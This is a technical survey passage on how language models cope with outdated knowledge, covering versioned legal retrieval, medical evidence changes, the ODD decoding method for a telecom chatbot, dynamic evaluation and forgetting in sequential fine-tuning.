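If a model has learned both the old and the new fact, adding a date to the question can be enough to get the right answer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on questions about who holds a post, such as head of state or football coach. It focused on cases where the model ranked the former holder first but could produce the current one when given a date. Putting a date before the question corrected 61% to 81% of these cases. They made up only 4% to 10% of the cases where the model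 knew the newer name well enough to be tested.

The current text of a law is not enough to answer questions about its earlier versions. The standard French corporate tax rate, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018, fell in steps and has been 25% since 2022, all under the same article number. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about past French tax rules. The models' average accuracy was 3.0% without sources and 2.7% with the current version of the right article. It rose to 98.3% when the software searched all versions and selected the one in force on the date in the question.

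The contrast is partly due to the test's design. Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that none of the models had answered from memory in four attempts, and the current text lacked the right figure for 208 of the 209. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that current models can easily find a number in the right text. The German cases also required a legal argument, and even with retrieval, only about half of the post-cutoff answers got full marks for reasoning.

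If the prompt includes the date and the applicable text, these largely determine the right answer, and the operator can leave the model's weights unchanged. When parliament amends a provision, someone enters an end date for the old version and adds the new one to the database. Some drift remains, because a court can give the same wording a new meaning. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) therefore argues that, where interpretation matters, a legal database should track how the interpretation has changed as well as how the text has.

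### Medical verdicts that later evidence changed

Medicine has the same problem without the complication of old cases. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduces MedChangeQA, a collection of 512 questions on which successive reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, reached different verdicts. In 2011, for example, there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the evidence suggested a small benefit.

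Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) would give the outdated one 33% of the time. The models did badly on the current verdicts, but the rate of outdated answers is weak evidence that they remembered the old ones.

Adding the first abstract from a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised the F1 scores of the five models tested by 3 to 16 points, but the best score was still only 42. The search did not select for recent papers or reviews, so a better search might help more.

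A doctor treating a patient today nearly always wants current guidance, so a medical question-answering system can usually prefer the newest source. A legal question-answering system that did the same would get the blood test and auditor cases wrong. Old medical guidelines still matter when someone has to judge a past treatment, but models handle them poorly. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on superseded guidelines was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones.

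### Where retrieval fails

Embedding search can find the wrong version of an amended provision, because two versions may differ by a single number and so have almost the same embeddings. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 355 versions of five amended British Acts. Ordinary embedding search led to correct answers 21% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 68% to 75% for a system that tracked versions and the changes between them. In a similar test on software manuals, a graph of versions did about as well as filtering by version label, and did better only once it also stored a record of each change.

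A filter also needs the right date. Huang and colleagues describe a dispute decided in 2023 over a guarantee given in 2016. A new law took effect between those dates, so someone has to work out which event determines the applicable law and whether an exception makes the new law apply retroactively. The German system could use a simple pattern-matching rule because every question stated when the facts occurred, but a client's letter may contain ten dates or none.

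Retrieval lets operators update a database instead of the model's weights, but they can neglect that too and leave the index stale. *LENS* (2026), a paper on document search unrelated to Seegmiller and Preum's framework of the same name, reused an old index after the collection had grown. The systems that relied on it lost most of their ability to answer questions about the added documents.

Giving a model an outdated document can also be worse than giving it none. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated text in the prompt led models to give wrong answers to questions they had otherwise answered correctly. Adding dates to the text made little difference, but large models responded almost perfectly to an explicit statement of when the text stopped applying. An operator should therefore write "repealed on December 31, 2024" beside an old provision rather than rely on its publication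 date.

Some changes to a document collection don't make it harder to answer questions from it. *Still Fresh?* (2026) found that 202 of 203 questions about the programming framework LangChain still had supporting documents in a later snapshot of the code and its documentation. Much of the code had moved to related projects that the snapshot also covered. Repealing a tax rate, by contrast, removes it from current law rather than moving it elsewhere.

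**The model prefers what it learned in training.** This seems to be rare when the prompt contains one clear source. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models followed a single well-written document about 96% of the time, even though it contradicted their training. They followed the contradicting document much less often when the prompt first gave evidence for what they had learned. A search that returns both the old and the new version of a law could create this situation.

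Models may also recognise a new rule but apply only part of it. In the guideline study by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%, and the gap was wider for the other 13 models. Some answers kept old advice, while others left out a condition, such as which patients the new advice covers. The prompt contained the old recommendation, so the old advice may not have come from training. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that fully incorporated the revision.

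The German results also leave it unclear why DeepSeek v3.2 applied the right version in fewer than half of its answers even with retrieval. It may have failed to use the text in its prompt, or it may have named the wrong statute in step 3 and never received the right text. Refusals by GPT-5.2 suggest that the search sometimes failed. With retrieval by embedding, GPT-5.2 refused 20 of the 84 multi-provision questions, probably because a provision it needed was missing.

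Some changes affect a skill or a convention. A programmer can look up the name of a new function, for example, but needs practice to use it well. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested whether models could write code for specified versions of software libraries and found that adding the right documentation helped only moderately. Few of the working programs written with that documentation used outdated functions, so it probably helped more with choosing functions than with writing code that works.

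Some information isn't in any document the model could look up, such as which wording will make a Stack Exchange question popular next month or how a company's support staff have begun to phrase their replies. The only evidence is new examples, which the operator has to use either to retrain the model or to adjust its output probabilities as it generates text.

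## A telecom chatbot adapted while it generates text

A phone company can use its latest transcripts to adjust a chatbot's output probabilities without changing its weights. Abu-Shaira and Shi's method, Online Domain-aware Decoding (ODD), stores recent token sequences in a tree, uses the tree to compute a second next-token distribution, and mixes that with the frozen model's distribution. Researchers have been mixing language models with a record of recent text since the 1980s, though Abu-Shaira and Shi present ODD as the first framework to handle concept drift this way.

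### Earlier methods that adapt during use

A word that appears once in a document is much more likely to appear again. "Tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page on tigers, but only 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Kuhn's *cache model* of 1988 used this regularity in speech recognition by raising the probability of recently used words. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) extended the idea to neural networks. Its cache stored each recent word with the network's internal vector for the text before it. When later text produced a similar vector, the stored word received extra probability. With 2,000 stored words, perplexity on a small Wikipedia dataset fell from 99.3 to 68.9 without any training.

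A year later, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, tested a larger memory on text that changes over the years. They trained a small recurrent network on news from 2007, froze it, and ran it on news up to 2011 while storing every word the model had read. The memory lowered perplexity on the 2011 news from 268.8 to 214.3. The frozen model adapted to drift during use, so ODD's claim to be first is hard to defend.

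Most of that gain probably did not come from correcting drift, because the memory also lowered perplexity on news from 2007 itself, from 220.9 to 166.5. The memory helped in every year but did not slow the decline. Between 2007 and 2011, perplexity rose by 22% without it and by 29% with it. The amount of text in the memory may have mattered more than its date. The network had trained on 2 million tokens, and by the end of each 10-million-token test the memory held five times as much text as the training set.

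Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, applied the same technique to a Transformer and called it kNN-LM, because it looks up the *k* stored contexts nearest to the current one. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.8 on books. Adding a memory built from books lowered it to 20.5, compared with 11.9 for a model trained on books. The best weight for the memory was 0.25 on text like the model's training data and 0.65 on the new domain. The right weight depends on how far the domain has moved, so an operator has to retune it as the domain changes.

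*Dynamic evaluation* changes the weights instead, by taking small training steps on the text the model has just processed. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) reports that this outperformed the other adaptation methods in its comparisons. ODD is a cache method that differs from the others mainly in looking up exact token sequences instead of similar vectors, and in computing a new mixing weight for every token.

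### The tree and its scores

When a new text arrives, the software inserts every token sequence up to a maximum length into the tree. Each entry records how often the sequence has occurred ($F$), its length in tokens ($L$) and when it last occurred. The paper's example has two texts, "Activate your plan 4G" and, one week later, "Please activate your plan 5G".

To predict the next token, the software looks up every ending of the current prefix. If the prefix ends in "activate your plan", it looks up that phrase, then "your plan", then "plan". Any token that has followed one of these endings becomes a candidate, and its score is

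$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\log(1+F)}{\max \log(1+F)} + \frac{L}{|\pi|} + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_{\max}}\right).$$

The three terms measure frequency, match length and recency. The maximum in the frequency term covers all candidates, and $|\pi|$ is the number of tokens in the prefix. $\Delta$ is how much older a candidate's last occurrence is than the newest candidate's, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest such gap. A candidate found through several endings keeps its best score. The terms can have different weights, but Abu-Shaira and Shi used equal weights throughout and left other choices to future work.

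Suppose the prefix is 20 tokens long and ends in "activate your plan". Both plan names, 4G and 5G, have occurred once, at a depth of four tokens, so they tie on frequency (1) and on length (4/20 = 0.2). For recency, 5G scores 1 as the newest candidate and 4G scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, as the oldest. The three scores average 0.73 for 5G and 0.52 for 4G.

The software then uses the best candidate's score as its probability and divides the remaining probability among the other candidates in proportion to their scores. Here 5G gets 0.73 and 4G gets 0.27. Every token outside the candidate set gets zero. If there are only two candidates and the best score is below one half, the runner-up wrongly receives the larger probability.

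The recency term is crude because it ignores how much time separates the candidates. With two candidates, the older one always scores 0.37, whether it last occurred a minute or a year before the newer one. The tree therefore picks up a new name quickly. If 4G has occurred 1,000 times and the matches are equally long, 5G needs only 12 occurrences to overtake it, provided that 5G also occurred last. But under gradual drift, a single new transcript that mentions 4G gives the recency advantage back to the old plan.

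The length of a match affects the score less as a reply grows. With a 40-token prefix, a four-token match adds 0.033 to the score and a two-token match adds 0.017. So a token that once followed "plan" in an unrelated sentence can score almost as high as one that followed the whole phrase.

### From two distributions to one token

The frozen model's confidence scores and the tree's are on different scales, so ODD first adjusts the model's *temperature*, the number $T$ that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A larger $T$ flattens the distribution, a smaller one sharpens it, and neither changes the ranking of the tokens. The software searches for the $T$ at which the model's highest probability equals the tree's.

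*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) also identifies temperature as crucial to kNN-LM, although its researchers tune the temperature of the memory's distribution, not the model's. In ODD's tests, leaving out the adjustment caused a mismatch between the two scales, but the ODD paper gives no figures for this.

Next, the software calculates a confidence for each side. The model's confidence depends on the entropy $H$ of its original distribution, before the temperature change, and on the vocabulary size $|V|$. The tree's confidence is simply its highest probability:

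$$c_{\text{LM}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log |V|}, \qquad c_{\text{tree}} = \max_y q_{\text{tree}}(y).$$

Two corrections follow. A disagreement penalty lowers the model's confidence by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. ODD computes it over the five most likely tokens on each side. An agreement bonus raises the tree's confidence according to $r$, the number of consecutive tokens on which the model and the tree have had the same top choice:

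$$c'_{\text{LM}} = c_{\text{LM}}\,(1 - \text{JSD}), \qquad c'_{\text{tree}} = c_{\text{tree}} + (1 - c_{\text{tree}})\, c_{\text{tree}}^2 \left(1 - e^{-r/3}\right).$$

The corrected confidences set the model's weight $\gamma$ in the final mixture, and the software outputs the most likely token in it:

$$\gamma = \frac{c'_{\text{LM}}}{c'_{\text{LM}} + c'_{\text{tree}}}, \qquad \tilde q(y) = \gamma\, q_{\text{LM}}(y) + (1-\gamma)\, q_{\text{tree}}(y).$$

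The table shows the two plan names at each of these steps, using the phone company's frozen model, which gives 4G a probability of 0.9. The calculations use natural logarithms and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, and include no agreement bonus.

| Step | 4G | 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tree | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Model after temperature matching | 0.73 | 0.27 |
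| Mixture, with a model weight of 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The chatbot still recommends the old plan. After the disagreement penalty, the model's confidence is 0.86 and the tree's is 0.73. When two distributions over two tokens are equally sharp, the one with more weight always determines which token ranks first. If the model had given its remaining probability only to tokens other than 5G, the penalty would have been larger, but 4G would still have won by 0.47 to 0.41. In the paper's experiment, new names did appear, so the trees there presumably held much more evidence than one sentence for each plan.

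The model's confidence is a weak signal because it is calculated by dividing entropy by its maximum, $\log |V|$, which is about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A model that splits its probability evenly between two plans has an entropy of only 0.69 nats and so a confidence of 0.94, barely below the 0.97 it would have with a 90/10 split. The measure can therefore detect uncertainty spread over many tokens, but not doubt between two product names.

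The agreement bonus can affect the output only where the model and the tree have different top tokens, because when they agree, the mixture outputs their shared choice whatever the weights. If the count of agreed tokens includes the current one, a disagreement resets it to zero and the bonus never changes the output. The bonus can help only if the software counts the streak up to the previous token. In that case, seven agreed tokens before the plan name would change the output in the example above to 5G. Abu-Shaira and Shi report that removing either correction made the system less robust, which suggests that they count the streak this way.

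### Staying close to the model or following the tree

The mixing weight sets the balance between *stability* (how close the output distribution stays to that of the base model, here the fine-tuned telecom model) and *adaptability* (how fully the output follows new evidence). Suppose, ignoring temperature matching, that the base model gives 4G a probability of 0.7, 5G 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1 combined, while the tree gives 4G 0.2 and 5G 0.8.

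At equal weights, 5G has a probability of 0.50 and 4G has 0.45. At a model weight of 0.6, the outdated 4G leads by 0.50 to 0.44. The answer switches at a weight of about 0.55, so a small change in the weight can reverse it even though the output distribution hardly changes. Averages over many tokens would not show this reversal, for the same reason that average drift hides a wrong plan name.

Abu-Shaira and Shi state the trade-off formally as an optimisation problem. The adapted distribution should be the one that minimises the sum of its divergences from the model and from the tree:

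$$\tilde q = \arg\min_q \big\{ D(q \,\|\, q_{\text{LM}}) + D(q \,\|\, q_{\text{tree}}) \big\}.$$

They do not say which divergence $D$ is. If it is the KL divergence, the solution is not the mixture that the algorithm computes. The two terms combine into

$$\sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)^2}{q_{\text{LM}}(y)\, q_{\text{tree}}(y)},$$

which is smallest when $q(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{q_{\text{LM}}(y)\, q_{\text{tree}}(y)}$. This is a normalised geometric mean. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) gives the general theorem for any number of distributions and any weights.

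The arithmetic mixture solves a different problem, with the arguments in the opposite order and weights added:

$$\tilde q = \arg\min_q \big\{ \gamma\, \text{KL}(q_{\text{LM}} \,\|\, q) + (1-\gamma)\, \text{KL}(q_{\text{tree}} \,\|\, q) \big\}.$$

The only part of this expression that depends on $q$ is the cross-entropy of the arithmetic mixture and $q$, which is smallest when the two are equal. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy, 2026) proves both results in a study of robots that have to merge their maps of where a target might be. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the arithmetic average is also optimal when $D$ is a squared distance. The objective as written would still give both sides equal weight, whereas the algorithm changes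 the weight at every token.

The difference affects what the chatbot can write:

| Token | Model | Tree | Arithmetic mixture, equal weights | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4G | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 5G | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Abdelnaby and colleagues describe the order that leads to the geometric mean as "zero-forcing", meaning that a token with zero probability in either distribution has zero probability in the result. The tree assigns zero probability to every token outside its candidate set, so a chatbot that minimised the stated objective could never write a word that had not followed the same phrase before, such as a new customer's name. The algorithm uses the arithmetic mixture, which keeps such words possible, so it is a better design than the objective meant to justify it.

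The one advantage of a geometric mean would be protection against mistakes in the tree. Suppose the model gives 4G 0.7 and an unfamiliar name 0.001, while the tree gives 4G 0.1 and the unfamiliar name 0.9. At equal weights, the arithmetic mixture ranks the unfamiliar name first, by 0.45 to 0.40, while the geometric mean gives it only about a tenth of the probability. The geometric mean is safer if the name is a typing error but wrong if it is this month's new plan, and the probabilities alone don't show which it is.

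Data compression programs also combine several predictions of the next symbol, using both kinds of average. *Linear and Geometric Mixtures* (2013) notes that geometric mixtures provide a theoretical basis for the mixing in PAQ, a family of such programs.

### Three kinds of drift in a support dataset

For their experiment, Abu-Shaira and Shi used about 26,000 customer-support samples from the data company Bitext, covering 26 kinds of request to a telecom provider. The samples contain placeholders for product or brand names. Abu-Shaira and Shi filled these with different names at different points in the sequence to create abrupt, incremental and gradual drift.

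A name can't change by degrees as a price can, so incremental drift here probably means a series of replacements. *OLR-WAA* (2025), a paper on regression under drift, sets it up this way, with a new concept after every 1,000 data points.

The model was GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), fine-tuned for ten epochs on 60% of the data, with 10% used for validation and 30% for testing. The experiment compared ODD with two ways of decoding the frozen model: greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token, and a temperature-scaled version. The temperature-scaled decoder never did better than the greedy one, so the table leaves it out. Higher is better in every column.

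| Drift and decoder | Exact match | Edit similarity | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity | ChrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, greedy | 0% | 0.759 | 0.652 | 0.803 | 0.865 | 80.4 | 0.911 |
| Abrupt, ODD | 9.6% | 0.796 | 0.679 | 0.828 | 0.968 | 83.1 | 0.928 |
| Incremental, greedy | 0% | 0.740 | 0.600 | 0.790 | 0.865 | 78.3 | 0.908 |
| Incremental, ODD | 5.2% | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.838 | 0.976 | 83.8 | 0.935 |
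| Gradual, greedy | 0% | 0.702 | 0.555 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 74.0 | 0.890 |
| Gradual, ODD | 3.7% | 0.790 | 0.663 | 0.825 | 0.971 | 82.8 | 0.928 |

Exact match is the share of replies identical to the reference reply. Edit similarity, BLEU, ChrF and ROUGE-L measure overlap in wording. Cosine similarity and BERTScore compare embeddings.

ODD did better on every measure under every kind of drift. Its ROUGE-L gain was 0.025 under abrupt drift, 0.048 under incremental drift and 0.065 under gradual drift, an average of 0.046. The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives the gradual-drift figure, 0.065, as the average. The 13.6% relative gain in cosine similarity also comes from gradual drift, but the gains under the other two kinds of drift were close, at 12% and 13%.

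ODD's ROUGE-L score varied little, from 0.825 to 0.838, while the greedy decoder's ranged from 0.760 to 0.803. The size of the gain therefore depended mostly on how badly the greedy decoder did. That depends on how many test replies contain names the frozen model did not learn, a number Abu-Shaira and Shi set when they built the data.

Overlap scores are also a poor guide to whether a customer gets the right answer. Under abrupt drift, the greedy decoder scored 0.803 on ROUGE-L but got no reply entirely right, because most of a support reply is standard wording that did not change. Exact match is too strict, since it counts a harmless rewording as a failure. The paper does not report the share of replies that name the right plan, which would be the most useful measure.

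In the paper's only sample reply, the correct version names the "Talk + Net Pack" plan from the brand "TalkNow Crew". The frozen model offered an outdated "Mobile Voice and Data Communication Service". ODD got the brand right but called the plan "Talk + Net Packet". The mixture chooses one token at a time, so the start of a name can come from the tree and its ending from the model, producing a plan the company has never sold. Abu-Shaira and Shi present ODD's reply as a successful adaptation.

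### What the experiment did not compare

Both of ODD's competitors were frozen, so neither could have learned a new name. Beating them shows that some information about recent text is better than none. Abu-Shaira and Shi excluded kNN-LM and document retrieval because these need external memory, but ODD's tree is also an external memory that someone has to keep up to date. They excluded retraining because it needs too much computation, but they didn't measure how much it needs, although their whole experiment ran on a single graphics processor.

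Pasting the current catalogue into the prompt would be a stronger baseline, since retrieval worked well for amended laws. GPT-2 medium might use a long prompt poorly, but current models are far more capable.

The original samples allow an even simpler solution, because they have placeholders where the plan names belong. A model trained on them would write the placeholder, and ordinary software could fill in the current name from a table. Such a system would have no drift in its product names. The experiment created drift by replacing the placeholders with fixed names before training, and measured how well ODD could undo it. Placeholders can't help when the procedure changes, for example when customers have to activate a plan in an app instead of by phone, but the experiment did not include such changes. The benchmark that Kim, Lee and colleagues built in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*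 would be a harder test, because its facts keep changing as new text arrives.

Unlike kNN-LM, ODD recognises only exact sequences, so a sentence about activating "the plan you chose" would not match "activate your plan". When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed a Transformer with counts of token sequences, perplexity improved by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM. Their counts came from text the model had already trained on, so counts from new text would probably help more.

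The tree's advantage is speed. Abu-Shaira and Shi report that updates and lookups take less than a millisecond per token, and that the confidence and temperature calculations add less than 0.2 milliseconds. Lookup time doesn't grow with the number of stored sequences. The 2017 nearest-neighbour cache took 433 seconds to process text that the network alone processed in 82 seconds.

The experiment also did not include a period without drift. Stability is half of the stated objective, but no result shows whether the tree makes replies worse when nothing has changed. The paper gives only averages over the whole test, so it is unclear how many new transcripts ODD needs after an abrupt change before it starts using the new name.

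#### Errors in the stream

ODD doesn't check whether new text is correct. If there are two candidate names with equally long matches, one that has just appeared for the first time outscores one that has appeared up to five times before. A single support agent's mistake could therefore change the tree's top choice for a recently introduced plan. More correct examples would protect against single errors, but not against common ones, such as customers continuing to call the new plan by its old name.

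The danger is greater if the chatbot's own replies enter the tree. Each outdated reply would then add to the count for 4G and make it the most recent candidate again. To prevent this, the operator would have to add only text from a trusted source, such as replies that a human agent has approved.

It is also unclear what the tree in the experiment contained. According to the paper, ODD can learn any new pattern, but the analysis of memory use assumes the tree stores only placeholder names, not whole conversations. Storing only placeholder names keeps the tree small and free of customers' personal details, but it requires a way to find the placeholders in each new transcript, because ordinary transcripts don't mark them. A tree built from raw transcripts avoids that work, but it could put one customer's account number into a reply to another customer.

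### Updating weights during use

Dynamic evaluation is again an active research topic. Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, treat the changing weights as memory in addition to what the model can hold in its prompt. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested the method on current open models. After every 128 tokens of a book, each model took one training step on a small part of its weights, and the weights returned to their original values before the next book.

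Adaptation lowered loss by 5% to 8% in three models with standard attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses earlier tokens. In one of them, it lowered loss more than giving the frozen model 16 times as much of the book as input. It lowered loss by less than 1% in two models that replace most of their attention layers with a running summary of the text, probably because the summary already adapts in a similar way.

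Saka concludes that the method lowered loss by adapting the model's style and vocabulary, not by storing facts. On eight benchmarks, cutting each document down to its last part reduced accuracy by 6 to 50 points, and training the model on the whole document first recovered none of that accuracy. A phone company could perhaps use the method to follow changes in how its staff phrase replies, but not to teach the chatbot a new price.

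Some recent models have a built-in table that resembles ODD's tree. Each row holds a list of numbers for certain sequences of two or three tokens, and the model looks up the rows that match the end of the prefix. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared training only this table with training an adapter, a small set of added weights, on seven tasks in a row. Updating the table changed the model's internal representations of general mathematics inputs by 26%, compared with 97% for the adapter. But the model learned the new tasks less well with the table, and the tasks stored in it interfered with one another. The trade-off between stability and adaptability therefore arises when updating weights as well as when adjusting output probabilities.

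A follow-up, *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), uses a small trained network to write new text into a removable memory layer on top of the table, without any training steps during use. Clearing the layer restores the original model. On news from late 2025, reading an article into this memory lowered the loss on later text about the same event by 0.068 nats per token. Filling the memory from a different article gave almost two-thirds of that gain, so most of the gain was not specific to the event. In a smaller prototype trained to answer questions, the memory kept all 16 facts after a second round of writing, while ordinary training steps kept two to four. But when Wu paraphrased the questions, the model did no better than with an empty memory.

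## Small models fine-tuned several times in a row

When a company fine-tunes its model on each new batch of transcripts, every update starts from the previous update's weights, so side effects can build up. The best known is *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones.

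In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) fine-tuned three models on three tasks in a row. The models were Google's Gemma 3 1B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 0.8B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, all small enough to run on a laptop. They learned to classify central bank statements as favouring higher or lower interest rates, then to answer school science questions, then to solve arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples, which gave only about 31 weight updates.

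The training method was *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed constant, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 16,000. The same correction was trained on all three tasks in turn, with no examples from earlier tasks.

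After each task, Paula and colleagues tested the model on all three tasks and compared its next-token distribution with the base model's on a fixed set of reference prompts. They recorded the change in entropy, the change in the *margin* (the log probability of the top token minus that of the runner-up) and the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model. The table gives the results, averaged over three runs. The accuracies before tuning were calculated from the gains reported in the paper.

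| Model and last task learned | Average accuracy, all three tasks | Change in entropy | Change in margin | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before tuning | 40.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, central banks | 52.2% | +0.57 | −6.48 | 3.02 |
| Gemma, science | 43.8% | +0.84 | −7.67 | 3.68 |
| Gemma, arithmetic | 32.0% | +1.54 | −7.80 | 8.02 |
| Qwen, before tuning | 38.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, central banks | 52.4% | −0.30 | −0.17 | 0.47 |
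| Qwen, science | 61.0% | −0.41 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 59.1% | −0.16 | −0.54 | 3.27 |
| Llama, before tuning | 42.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, central banks | 53.7% | −0.70 | −0.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama, science | 57.8% | −0.91 | +0.26 | 0.66 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 48.5% | −0.43 | +0.14 | 3.80 |

Gemma's KL divergence from the base model went from 3.0 to 3.7 to 8.0 nats. At 8.0 nats, the tokens the tuned model produces are, on geometric average, about 3,000 times as likely under it as under the base model. Qwen and Llama stayed below 0.7 nats for two tasks and then jumped on arithmetic. Their next-token predictions also became slightly more concentrated, while Gemma's became much more spread out.

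To measure forgetting, Paula and colleagues used *backward transfer*. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and there are $K$ tasks, then

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(a_{K,j} - a_{j,j}\right).$$

By the end, Gemma had lost an average of 19.3 points on the first two tasks and Llama had lost 5.2, while Qwen had gained 3.0. Much of Gemma's loss came early, when its accuracy on central bank statements fell from 54.7% right after training on them to about 31% after training on the science questions.

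Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. Qwen dropped from 49.0% to 37.9% and Llama from 44.0% to 24.3%, probably because the training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have stopped working through the steps. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a reasoning model fine-tuned on medical answers that included no reasoning. Its replies became 29% shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. This kind of damage comes from the format of the training data and would occur in a single update too.

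The format may also explain some of the jump in KL divergence. Paula and colleagues measured only the first token of the reply to each reference prompt. A model that used to open with a sentence and now opens with a bare number would show a very large change in that token.

### How new examples change old answers

Suppose the phone company's model scores 5G against 4G by adding two weights, one shared by all requests about plans and one specific to the type of request, such as activating or cancelling. The sum is the log of the odds of 5G. At first, the odds are one to nine for both types, with a shared weight of −2.2 and type-specific weights of zero. The new transcripts contain only activations, and 5G is the right answer in 80% of them.

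1. The model gives 5G too little probability on the new transcripts, so its loss is high.
2. Training computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. Both weights count equally towards the score for an activation, so both move by the same amount.
3. The score for activations has to rise by 3.6, from −2.2 to 1.4, and each weight supplies half of that.
4. Cancellations also use the shared weight, so their score rises by 1.8. The probability of 5G for a cancellation goes from 10% to 40%.

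No transcript mentioned a cancellation, and the customers who cancel may still mostly have 4G. In general, for a small step of size $\eta$ on the new data, the loss on the old data changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the gradients for the old and new examples point in opposing directions, training on the new examples raises the loss on the old ones, and nothing lowers it again because the training loss doesn't include the old examples. Chen and colleagues call this a *collision* between new updates and old knowledge. They divide the remedies into mixing in old examples (replay), restricting how far important weights can move, and giving each task its own weights.

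In the phone company example, the old behaviour most at risk may be the procedures that resemble the changed one but have not themselves changed. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how training on one subject affected tasks at different distances from it. With the self-distillation method they studied, tasks very close to the training data and tasks very far from it mostly improved, while tasks in between had the largest losses.

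### Distance from the base model as a warning sign

After an update, an operator can't retest everything the model could do before. KL divergence is an attractive substitute because it needs only the old and new models and some unlabelled prompts. The main evidence that it tracks forgetting comes from *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They fine-tuned a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, using five methods with about 500 runs of each under different settings, then measured how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the base model, measured on the digits alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

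Distance from the base model matters in this experiment because several answers are correct. For an image of a 3, any odd digit counts as correct, but one set of training labels called every odd digit a 1, which forced an unnecessary change. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the base model's predictions, the network forgot less than with any other method they tested. Support transcripts have the same problem because there are many good ways to word a reply, and human agents rarely use the wording the model would produce.

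Paula and colleagues measured KL divergence from the base model on reference prompts rather than on the new task, and their results show how hard it is to set an alarm level. Gemma's average accuracy peaked when the model was already 3.0 nats from its base, while Qwen finished at 3.3 nats with an accuracy of 59.1%. Across all the tuned versions, greater divergence went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.85). When Paula and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the correlation was only −0.29, and Gemma finished 7.4 nats from its base with about the same accuracy as before any tuning. They conclude that KL divergence is useful for monitoring but not yet for deciding when to intervene.

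#### When the old answer ought to go

The updates in this study changed the task, whereas a deployed model usually faces the same task in a changing domain. Training a model on arithmetic does not change whether a central bank statement favoured higher rates, so any drop in the model's score on those statements is a real loss. Under real drift, the update is meant to cause some of the loss. The phone company's old model answers 4G and is right on 90% of last year's activation requests. A properly updated model answers 5G and is right on 10% of them, so its backward transfer is −80 points.

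Distance from the base model is misleading in the same way. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among distributions containing only right answers, the one closest to the old model keeps those answers in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the old model is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the old model gave to right answers. If 5G becomes the only right plan and the old model gave it a 10% probability, the smallest full correction is 2.3 nats at that token. If the right answer is a new name that the old model gave a one-in-a-million chance, the smallest full correction is 13.8 nats.

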